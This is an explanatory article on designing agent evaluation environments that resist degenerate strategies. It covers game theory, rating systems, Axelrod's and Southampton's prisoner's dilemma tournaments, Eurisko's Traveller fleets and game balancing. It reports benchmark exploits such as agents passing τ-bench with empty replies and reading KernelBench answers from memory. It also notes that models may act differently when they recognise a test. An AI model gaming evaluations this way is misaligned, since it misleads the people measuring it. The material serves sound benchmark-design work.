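# Designing agent evaluation environments that resist a single degenerate strategy

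## What a degenerate strategy is and how it spoils a test

An agent evaluation environment is a game, simulation or set of tasks that researchers use to measure what an artificial agent can do. It includes the rules, the simulator that runs them, the scoring, the opponents and anything else that affects the score. Researchers use these environments to test chess programs, bots that play the video game StarCraft, and language models that write code or bluff one another in text games. The designers usually want to measure a particular ability, such as planning ahead, adapting to a new opponent or cooperating with a partner, and they treat the score as a measure of that ability.

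A degenerate strategy is a simple strategy that wins without the ability the designers wanted to measure, so a high score may not show that an agent has that ability. If the strategy relies on a flaw in the simulator, the scoring or the tournament rules, it is also an exploit. τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline customers, allowed a degenerate strategy. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that the scoring counted an empty reply as a success on those tasks. An agent that only returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

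τ-bench violated what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. The "only if" half failed because the empty agent solved some tasks without any knowledge of airline tickets. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had some problem with task validity.

When agents play each other, how good a strategy is also depends on what the other agents do. Game theory has terms for describing this.

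### Strategies, payoffs and dominance

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, covering every situation that could come up. A payoff matrix lists the strategies and shows what each one earns against each of the others. For a single round of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the row player earns:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
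| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest against that opponent. Paper is the best response to someone who always throws rock. It is still the best response to someone who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, though the average gain falls to a quarter of a point per round.

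An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each shape at random a third of the time, so any strategy averages zero against either of them. Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't win tournaments because it also averages zero against weak opponents. To come first, a program has to predict its opponents' throws. Iocaine Powder, which won an international programming competition for the game in 1999, searched past throws for a sequence resembling the latest few and guessed the next throw from what had followed. Even a game this simple can therefore test the ability to spot patterns in an opponent's behaviour.

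A beats B if it wins more than half the time. Results are transitive if A also beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. They are cyclic if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as with rock, scissors and paper.

One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and better in at least one case. The dominance is strict if it does better in every case. A dominant strategy dominates every alternative, at least weakly. Rock-paper-scissors has none, because each throw loses to a throw that another would have tied or beaten.

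### A well, then a stick of dynamite

A French version of rock-paper-scissors adds a fourth throw, the well. It beats rock and scissors, which fall into it, and loses to paper, which covers it.

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors | against well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| well | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows for rock and well show that both lose to paper and beat scissors. Well does better against the other two moves: it beats rock, which rock only ties, and it ties well, which rock loses to. So well weakly dominates rock, and a sensible player stops throwing rock. But well is not a dominant strategy, because paper beats it. Without rock, the remaining moves form a cycle: paper beats well, well beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. The new equilibrium is to play each of those a third of the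 time, and a player who sticks to rock against it loses a third of a point per round on average. Adding well makes rock useless, but predicting the opponent matters as much as it did before.

If the game adds dynamite, which beats all four other throws and ties with itself, dynamite weakly dominates every other throw. (The dominance isn't strict, because paper also earns the full point against rock; it would be strict if a dynamite win paid two points.) Any competent player who reads the rules will throw dynamite every time, so every round between competent players ends in a tie. A program with a superb model of its opponent then earns the same score as a one-line program that always throws dynamite, and accidents decide the final ranking. For example, if every agent sends a garbled move by chance about once in a hundred rounds, the ranking depends on which agents happen to send fewer.

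A strategy can spoil a game in this way without being dominant. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang et al., 2021) discusses a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth throw that earns 2/5 of a point against each of the other three. The fourth throw dominates none of them, since each earns more against the throw it beats, as rock does when it earns a full point against scissors. Yet any player who still uses the old throws some of the time loses on average to one who always uses the new throw, so the only equilibrium is for both players to use it always. The new throw is also easy to overlook. One training method, which pushes agents to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses, stops without ever trying it if it starts from any of the other three. A designer whose search finds no degenerate strategy therefore probably has only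 limited assurance that none exists.

An agent's score also depends on the field, the set of opponents it faces. If every other program in a rock-paper-scissors tournament always throws rock, an agent that always throws paper gets a perfect score without predicting anything, although it would lose every round to one that always throws scissors. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose judging an agent by its worst result against any possible opponent. Nobody can test an agent against every possible opponent, so in practice the measure is only as good as the variety of the field.

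### Where the trouble can sit

Some degenerate strategies come from the rules of the game. Early editions of the card game Magic: The Gathering allowed card combinations that could defeat an opponent on the first turn, an example that Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?* takes from the textbook *Rules of Play*.

Other degenerate strategies exploit flaws in the simulator, including in the code that enforces its rules. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory. Zhu and colleagues report that agents could read the answers there instead of computing anything.

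The remaining place is the tournament, meaning its scoring, matchmaking and entry rules. For example, an agent's rating goes up if somebody enters many copies of an opponent it beats (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018, *Re-evaluating Evaluation*).

These problems need very different repairs, so it helps to identify which one is present. Perfecting the simulator won't fix a broken card game, and changing the cards won't stop people from entering copies.

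### What the score measures after a collapse

In the dynamite game, strong and weak agents end up looking alike. A degenerate strategy does a different kind of damage earlier, while only some entrants know it. Suppose four agents out of ten have found dynamite. Those four beat the other six and tie among themselves, so the results table has a clear gap that looks like a difference in skill but reflects who found dynamite. Finding it may take some cleverness, and a designer who wants to test for that can fairly count it, but once it has been found, anyone can copy it.

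A dominant strategy does no harm to a test if carrying it out takes the skill being tested. The dominant strategy in a hundred-metre sprint is to run flat out, and the race still measures speed very well. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, has a perfect line of play that a child can memorise, so games between competent adults end in draws. Chess, being finite, also has a perfect line of play, but nobody can memorise it, and playing close to it takes the calculation and judgement that people use chess to test.

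Similar play among the top-ranked agents is therefore weak evidence of a degenerate strategy. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, a contest between language-model agents, found that the leaders in the troop-allocation game Colonel Blotto gave closely similar responses. The agents might all have found an easy exploit or learned the same difficult skill. To tell which, evaluators have to check how well an agent can score while doing very little, as Zhu and colleagues did with their empty replies.

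### Elo and TrueSkill

Most contests boil their results down to a rating, a single skill number for each player estimated from match results. The best-known system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, a half for a draw) is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Player A's expected score is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, about 0.76 with a 200-point lead and about 0.91 with a 400-point lead. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, often 16 or 32, so upsets move ratings much more than expected results do. With K at 32, a player rated 1600 gains about 8 points for beating one rated 1400 and drops about 24 for losing.

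Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* generalises this with a rating system they developed at Microsoft for online console games. The system describes each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a spread, σ, which represents the uncertainty of the estimate. A newcomer starts at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. The model assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around their skill, that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and that a game is drawn when two performances fall within a small margin of each other. It can therefore rate individuals from team games and from games with more than two sides. Microsoft's leaderboards showed μ − 3σ, a cautious figure that starts at zero, so a player reached the top only when their skill was almost certainly high. TrueSkill is still used for AI agents. *How We Calculate TrueSkill* describes the modified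 version used by TextArena, a text-game platform that also hosted the *MINDGAMES* contest.

Both systems assume that one number per player is enough to predict who beats whom. Rating gaps add up in Elo, so if A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, Elo predicts that A will beat C 91% of the time. The assumption fails when strategies form a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all end up with the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even match between paper and rock, although paper wins every time.

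Real agents can also beat each other in a cycle. In match data that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, a version of the Go program AlphaGo with a value network (which judges positions) beat one with a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy version beat another program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings for these programs predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that researchers have found violations of transitivity even in human chess.

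A single number can also misrank players in a perfectly transitive game, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show with a family of three-player examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is favored against both opponents, so it ought to rank first. But if all three meet equally often, Elo ratings follow total scores, and B averages 70% to A's 55%. B ranks first because it beats C much more often than A does.

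Entering copies exploits the same gap. If one rock player, one paper player and ten scissors players all play each other once, rock scores 10 out of 11 and paper 1 out of 11, although no one has changed how they play and paper still beats rock. The schedule can have a similar effect. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results don't fit Elo's assumption, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. Some rating methods allow for cycles, but they need more than one number per player.

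TrueSkill's σ measures uncertainty about a player's rating, not whether a single rating is the right thing to estimate, so it shrinks as games accumulate even when the game is cyclic. It also doesn't reveal a collapse onto one strategy. If every player threw dynamite for a thousand rounds, TrueSkill would give them all nearly the same μ, with a small σ. Those estimates would be correct, since the players are equal at that game, but they wouldn't show which players can predict an opponent. A narrow range of ratings is at least a reason to look more closely at a contest. Herbrich and colleagues noticed that games of chance such as single-game backgammon produced a narrow range, while semi-realistic racing games produced a wide one.

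## The iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it around 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Albert Tucker with the name and with the story about prison sentences that usually goes with it. The standard payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

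| | other cooperates | other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is strictly dominant. Yet two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Like the dynamite game, a tournament of single rounds would collapse to one strategy, which here is defecting.

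Playing many rounds against the same opponent (the "iterated" game) changes this, because a player can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose an opponent cooperates until you defect once, and then defects forever. If you always defect, you get 5 points and then 1 per round, so by the third round you have 7 points, while steady cooperation would have given you 9. But against an opponent that always defects, the best response is to defect from the start. No program can play best against both opponents, because it has to make its first move before it knows which one it faces. So a long enough game has no dominant strategy.

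A fixed length makes defection the rational choice again, at least in theory. If both players know that round 200 is the last, neither has any reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in round 199 then can't win cooperation in round 200, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 199, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument doesn't apply when the players can't tell which round will be the last.

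### Axelrod's two tournaments

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes two tournaments he ran to find out how to play the repeated game well. For the first, he invited game theorists to submit programs and received fourteen. Each played 200-move games against every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, a program that chose its moves by chance. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average points per game. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each in a game, and two that always defected would get 200.

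Tit for Tat won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, submitted it. It was the shortest program in the tournament, at four lines, and the longest, at 77 lines, came last among the entries. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that never defects first, except perhaps in the last couple of moves. These eight averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401.

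Programs that defected first tended to start cycles of retaliation that they couldn't end. Joss, for example, played Tit for Tat but defected a tenth of the time after its opponent had cooperated. In one game against Tit for Tat, Joss's first random defection led the two programs to take turns defecting, and a second one on move 25 led both to defect on every remaining move. Joss won the game by 241 points to 236, but two programs that never defected first would have scored 600 each.

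Axelrod found three programs that would have finished ahead of Tit for Tat in this field if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample submission, so any of them could have won by submitting it. Another was Look Ahead, the winner of a preliminary tournament whose results had gone out to most of the contestants.

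The remaining one was a corrected version of Downing, a tournament entry. Downing estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, then chose the moves with the best long-run score. It initially assumed that opponents wouldn't respond to its moves, so it defected on its first two, provoked retaliation and finished tenth. With a more optimistic initial assumption, it would have won by a large margin. If the aim had been to measure how well programs model their opponents, Tit for Tat would count as a degenerate strategy, since it has no model. But Downing's case suggests that a program with a good model could have scored well in this field.

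Axelrod gave everyone who entered the second round a detailed analysis of the first, including the programs that would have won. In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) noted that the 62 entrants could therefore draw on the first round's lessons. He also changed the rules so that entrants no longer knew when a game would end, giving each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last. In practice, he drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair.

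Some entrants concluded from the first round that nice, forgiving programs do well. Of the 62 programs, 39 were nice, and the biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats. Others concluded that if everyone else was going to be forgiving, they could score more by exploiting that. David Gladstein's program Tester defects on the first move to test its opponent's response. If its opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it settles into defecting on every other move.

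Tester never defects twice in a row against Tit for Two Tats, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates. Once the pattern sets in, Tester averages 4 points per move and Tit for Two Tats averages 1.5. Over a whole game, Tit for Two Tats got about 227 points against Tester, while Tit for Tat got 452. Tit for Two Tats would have won the first round, but the same rule came 24th in the second.

The programs that tried to exploit forgiving opponents didn't do well either. Tester came 46th, and Tranquilizer, which waits until cooperation is established before it tries defecting, came 27th. Other programs retaliated often enough that both lost more points than they gained. Tit for Tat won again, averaging 434.7 points per game to the runner-up's 433.9. Unbroken cooperation would have earned 453. Although the rules allowed people to submit someone else's program, only Rapoport had entered Tit for Tat.

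### How far Tit for Tat's success depended on the field

Axelrod checked whether a different mix of entries would have produced a different winner. He found that programs' scores against just five of the entries explained 96% of the variance in their overall scores. He treated those five as representatives of larger groups and recalculated the results as if each group in turn had been five times as big. A sixth recalculation did the same for the part of the scores that the five didn't explain. Tit for Tat came first in five of the six recalculated tournaments and second in the other, behind a program that had finished 49th in the real tournament.

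He also simulated a thousand generations in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score, and Tit for Tat led throughout. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, gained ground for about 200 generations, then died out because the weak programs it exploited had already disappeared.

These tests are weaker than they look because they only reshuffle the submitted programs, many of which were written with Tit for Tat in mind. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for Tat won 63% of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of Tit for Tat with ways to escape mutual retaliation, won most of the rest. When Knight and colleagues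 added one to four newer programs to the field, Tit for Tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time.

Tit for Tat did much worse under other conditions. It fell out of the top ten when each move had a 1% chance of flipping. In a field of 272 programs, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Eleven of the top sixteen were computer-trained programs that used methods from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). Despite the paper's title, these strategies aren't dominant in the game-theory sense. They were trained to score highly against more than 170 known opponents, and the field of 272 came largely from the same library, so part of their success comes from facing familiar opponents.

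Axelrod scored programs by points rather than games won, which also favoured Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a game, because it defects only after its opponent has, so it finishes either level or 5 points behind. If Axelrod had counted wins, Tit for Tat would have had none, and no program could have beaten one that always defects.

Tit for Tat's strength also depends on the payoffs. Axelrod proves that in a population of Tit for Tat players, nobody gains by switching strategy as long as the chance of another round is high enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that chance must be at least two-thirds. Raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 5.9 keeps the game a prisoner's dilemma but raises the required chance to about 97%.

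One reasonable reply to the point about scoring is that counting wins would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, a contest to beat the other player in which mutual cooperation is worth nothing. As for the field, Axelrod claimed only that Tit for Tat does well in a wide range of fields, and he proved that no strategy can be best in every field if the future matters enough. The reruns support a narrower claim, that Tit for Tat does well when most of the other programs are cooperative and moves are free of errors.

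### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the repeated game can fix a relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this "zero-determinant", after a step in their proof.

Suppose a player, X, looks only at the previous round. X cooperates with probability p₁ if both players cooperated in it, p₂ if only X did, p₃ if only the opponent Y did, and p₄ if neither did. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds, over a long game, that end in each of those four ways. X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of rounds. But each of X's moves depends on the round before, so that share must also equal v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄. Therefore

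v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0

X can choose the four probabilities so that this becomes an equation about scores. If they are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, the numbers multiplying v₁ to v₄ are −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. In each of the four outcomes, that is 1/26 of (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1). So the average scores per round, s_X and s_Y, must satisfy

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

This strategy is a form of extortion. Mutual defection would give each player 1 point per round, and X takes three-quarters of whatever the two players earn above that. Y's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives Y about 1.91 points per round and X about 3.73.

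Extortion works only on opponents that give in. When two such extortionists meet, both equations can hold only if each player gets 1 point per round. An extortionist also gets 1 point per round against Tit for Tat, which always scores almost the same as its opponent.

By the same arithmetic, a lone extortionist among players who always cooperate earns 3.73 points per round to their 3, so extortion at first becomes more common in a population where successful strategies spread. But extortionists then meet each other more often, and once they make up four-ninths of the population they earn no more than the cooperators. In a population of extortionists and Tit for Tat players, the extortionists would die out, because they earn 1 point per round against everyone, while Tit for Tat players earn 3 against one another.

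Other zero-determinant strategies are generous. ZD-GTFT-2 ensures that it falls short of 3 points per round by twice as much as its opponent does. It therefore loses to any opponent that defects, but earns the full 3 points with one that cooperates consistently. Knight and colleagues added it and other programs from a later tournament to Axelrod's second field, and it came first with 2.834 points per round. Tit for Tat came fourth with 2.812. The remaining zero-determinant strategies were scattered throughout the ranking.

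### Southampton's 112 programs

Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised a twentieth-anniversary competition in 2004. It included a league with noise, in which moves sometimes went wrong, and the organisers invited people to enter more than one program. A group from the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs, as four teams of 28, and one of its programs won. (The figure of 112 comes from the group's own paper. A press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) gave 60.) The university's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* described the method as collusion.

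*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the team strategy worked. Every program in a team opened each game with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. One member was the leader. When an ordinary member recognised the leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game and let the leader defect. When it met a stranger, it always defected. The leader played Tit for Tat against strangers.

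Leaving aside the opening moves, the leader gets 5 points per round from each helper, where mutual cooperation would have paid 3. A rival gets at most 1 point per round from a helper, because the helper always defects. So each helper puts the leader 4 points per round ahead of its rivals, or 800 points over a 200-round game. Suppose a rival plays so well that it earns half a point more per round than the leader against each of 100 other programs. That adds up to 50 points per round, and 13 helpers are enough to cancel it, since 13 × 4 = 52. Better play can only gain so much, but with total points deciding the winner and no limit on entries, the gain from adding helpers has no ceiling. (A ranking that ignored copies would count identical helpers only once.)

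Southampton programs took the top three places in the league without noise. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, reports that the best of them scored 117,057 points, about 16% more than the best program from outside the group. Slany and Kienreich, rival entrants with the same idea, had submitted a leader with more than 10,000 separately named helpers, but the organisers accepted only one of the helpers. The two estimate that with 10,000 helpers they would have scored about 10.1 million points, compared with 2.1 million for Southampton.

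Noise can corrupt the passwords. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs exchange a seven-move password without any errors only 23% of the time. The Southampton group treated this as the problem of sending a message over a noisy line, and used an error-correcting code. Their seven opening moves contained enough redundancy to repair one error, which raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. The following year they used a fifteen-move version that could repair three errors, which raised the chance to 89%.

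For 2005 the organisers capped entries at 20 per institution, but teams still took part, and by then many more people had copied the idea. Slany and Kienreich's leader won the noise-free league, and Southampton's won the noisy one by 5%. A cap would have to be very low to work. When Rogers and colleagues simulated noisy tournaments against 18 independent programs, a leader with one helper won 48% of the time, and one with four helpers won 96% of the time. With four helpers, the leader scored 22% more than an ordinary Tit for Tat program in the same tournament, although both played the same way against programs outside the team.

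Rogers and colleagues also tested formats that other researchers had proposed as a remedy. One repeats the tournament and each time removes the program with the lowest total so far, to try to eliminate the helpers that sacrifice themselves. With noise this backfired, because most programs couldn't keep cooperation going, while the helpers recognised and cooperated with each other. The helpers therefore scored well and survived, and the team of five won every time. Removing the program with the lowest score in the latest tournament, rather than overall, reduced the team's wins to 55%, but largely by making the results more random.

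The organisers also held a league in 2005 with one program per team. Even there, Slany and Kienreich at first suspected collusion, because two of the weakest programs switched to steady cooperation after certain openings and let the winner exploit them. But both programs did the same against Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which had no arrangement with them, so the pattern was probably accidental. Slany and Kienreich argue that no general procedure can tell whether a set of programs is colluding. Even if they are wrong, a rule against collusion would be hard to enforce from the moves alone.

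### Language models as players

A language model's training data is likely to include textbooks and papers about the prisoner's dilemma. This prior knowledge of the game makes the model's moves hard to interpret.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) reports experiments in which three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large) played ten-round games in pairs. The prompts called the moves Option A and Option B and avoided moral language. In some games the researchers multiplied every payoff by 10 or by 0.1, which doesn't change any best response. They also ran a three-player game about paying into a common pool. Across these experiments, cooperation varied with the incentives and the prompt language (English or Vietnamese), and the models shifted towards defection near the end.

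The argument about a known last round predicts late defection. A model that defects late might have worked that out from the rules or repeated what it had read, and its moves alone don't show which. Neutral labels help a little, but a model can still recognise the pattern of payoffs. The effect of language is more informative, since a player that reasoned only from the payoffs would play the same way in Vietnamese as in English.

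The essay *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* objects that behaviour learned from these famous games may not carry over to more complex settings. It also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that a model with little strategic ability may cooperate for no strategic reason. The essay recommends measuring separate properties, such as how easily others can exploit an agent, across many different tasks, then using simulated dilemmas to check predictions made from those measurements. Another option is to change the game. The *MINDGAMES* contest at NeurIPS 2025 used a three-player version, though a model that knows the original may still recognise it.

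## The Traveller fleet contests and methods for balancing a game

Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame based on the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller, had more than a hundred pages of rules, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has only a few. In 1981 and 1982, a computer program's fleets won the game's national tournament by using combinations of rules that its designers hadn't foreseen.

Each player had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, which then fought other fleets in a six-round knockout. A ship had about 50 parameters, such as armour, agility, fuel and weapons, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Most battles needed little tactical skill, so the designs usually decided the result.

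Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the winning program, Eurisko, to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in any field. He typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun (*Nature of Heuristics III*, 1983). The game's designers had calculated that the best fleet would be about twenty giant ships, and most human entrants designed similar ones.

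Eurisko changed a fleet, at first randomly, and simulated a battle between the old and new versions. It compared the winner with the loser and proposed several rules that could explain the result, such as "more armour is better". It checked these against earlier battles, then designed new fleets to decide between the rules that still fitted. The surviving rules guided the next changes. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Eurisko kept all three but tried a very different design next. The process took 1,300 hours of computing. Lenat reviewed the results every morning, removing rules that seemed wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

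### Why the 1981 fleet won

Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons and no big gun. Lenat gives approximate numbers of surviving ships for a typical battle:

| | Eurisko | opponent |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | 96 | 20 |
| after one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| after two | 70 | 11 |
| after four | 46 | 1 |

An enormous gun could destroy a ship with one shot, but only one ship at a time. Each hit destroyed about 1% of Eurisko's fleet, while each giant ship the opponent lost was 5% of its fleet. In the first exchange, Eurisko lost 16% of its ships and the opponent lost 25%. In the second, Eurisko lost 14% and the opponent lost 27%.

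Some other features relied on oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most ships also carried a single laser, which was useless in combat but absorbed damage.

The fleet included a tiny, fast ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko found this design when a lifeboat, the only ship left in a losing fleet, survived round after round. Damaged ships could repair themselves behind the front line, so a player who was losing could leave the tiny ship in front, repair everything else and start the battle again. In the final, Lenat pointed this out to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

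The repair trick was clearly an exploit. The swarm of armoured ships is harder to classify, because the contest was about finding a good design and another entrant came second with a similar but less extreme fleet. But as with dynamite, anyone who had seen the swarm could copy it.

### The rule changes and the second win

Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, drafted rule changes for 1982. His *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) reports that the most successful ships of 1981 were "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles. Missiles weighed nothing, launchers never ran out of them, and some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. Housman proposed limiting ammunition, making the enormous guns harder to disable, giving every shot a small chance of hitting, abolishing repairs, and stopping designers from adding single weapons just to absorb damage.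 He planned to use the changes in consolation rounds until the organisers officially adopted them.

The organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Rule changes also made big guns much cheaper, according to Lenat, but Eurisko's next fleet still had none. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour at all, the reverse of the year before. Many of the program's old design rules no longer worked, but some general ones still worked, including the advice to choose a nearly extreme value for almost everything. The fleet won, and the other finalist resigned without firing a shot.

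The repair ban had worked against the strategy it targeted. But the remaining rules still interacted in ways that nobody had explored, and Lenat says the new rules created further combinations. Organisers who block only the strategies they have seen can miss others, so they need to search again after each rule change.

This second win is less well documented than the first. Housman's draft supports the claim that armoured missile ships won in 1981. Traveller players have also preserved a listing of the 1981 fleet, which collins355 reproduced in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* and which includes 75 slow, armoured missile ships. For 1982 there is little evidence besides Lenat's own reports. When Pete asked for a listing of the 1982 fleet in the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, nobody produced one.

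The account of how the organisers reacted also comes from Lenat. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), he says they announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament. He also says that after he won again, they asked him not to return and threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko won in 1983. Johnson quotes no organiser. However, the draft rules date from February 1982, five months before the tournament, and the path of the surviving computer file includes Lenat's initials, so he probably knew about many of the proposed changes well before the final version came out.

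### Viable options

Commercial game designers often deal with dominant strategies, because players get bored when only one way of playing works. They call adjusting a game "balancing". In *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 1*, the game designer Sirlin defines a balanced game as one in which a reasonably large number of the player's options are viable, especially among experts. By this definition, a game with thousands of options is unbalanced if they all lose to the same move.

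Sirlin distinguishes this from fairness, which means that equally skilled players have roughly equal chances of winning even if they start with different characters or armies. Only options that players are locked into at the start need to be fair to one another. For example, a shooting game can have two excellent weapons and three terrible ones lying around the map, provided each terrible one is good against one of the excellent ones.

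In *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 2*, Sirlin considers the number of viable options rather than their share of the total. He estimates that about 10 of the 54 characters in the fighting game Marvel vs. Capcom 2 are good enough for tournaments. He calls this a success because it is hard to make ten characters that are fair to one another, though he would rather have left out the other 44.

### Costs and counters

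Designers can weaken a dominant option by making it more expensive, or encourage players to use a neglected one by making it cheaper. In the strategy game Company of Heroes 2, heavy tanks cost so much that players could rarely build them, and a developer writing in Game Developer reports that adjusting the cost made them viable.

The right cost for a unit is hard to work out because its value depends on what it fights. The same article compares two Sherman tanks, each with 7 health and 3 damage, with one Tiger that has 10 health and 8 damage. Suppose both sides fire at the same moment each round. In the first round, the Shermans take 6 health from the Tiger and the Tiger destroys one of them. In the second, the remaining Sherman takes 3 more and the Tiger destroys it, surviving with 1 health. Three Shermans would destroy the Tiger in two rounds and have one tank left. In this matchup, a Tiger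 is therefore worth more than two Shermans and less than three. Raising its damage from 8 to 80 wouldn't change either result because it would still destroy only one tank per shot, a weakness shared by the giant ships in Traveller.

Designers can also add a counter, an option that beats the strong one. The counter then needs a counter of its own, or it may become the new dominant option. Sirlin's example comes from a version of Street Fighter that he worked on. Honda, a sumo wrestler, wants to get close to Ken with a flying "torpedo" attack, and Ken throws fireballs to stop him. Sirlin gave Honda a short torpedo that destroys fireballs. Ken can respond by holding back the fireball and sweeping Honda's legs as he lands, but the original long torpedo beats that. The table shows who comes out ahead:

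| | Ken throws a fireball | Ken waits and sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Honda uses the long torpedo | Ken | Honda |
| Honda uses the short torpedo | Honda | Ken |

Neither player has a move that is best against both of the other's moves, so each has to predict what the other will do. Sirlin recommends checking for this pattern throughout a game, although he accepts some situations in which one player has practically won.

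### Win rates and pick rates

Many developers look for balance problems by combining each character's win rate with how often players choose it, according to *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024). Either number can be misleading on its own.

Suppose a new character wins 70% of its matches against every other character and 50% against itself. If a tenth of players choose it, its overall win rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 70% = 68%, which is an obvious warning. If nine-tenths choose it, its win rate falls to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%, which looks balanced. The character is as strong as before, but most of its matches are now against copies of itself. A designer can avoid being misled by leaving out those matches or checking the win rate for each pairing separately.

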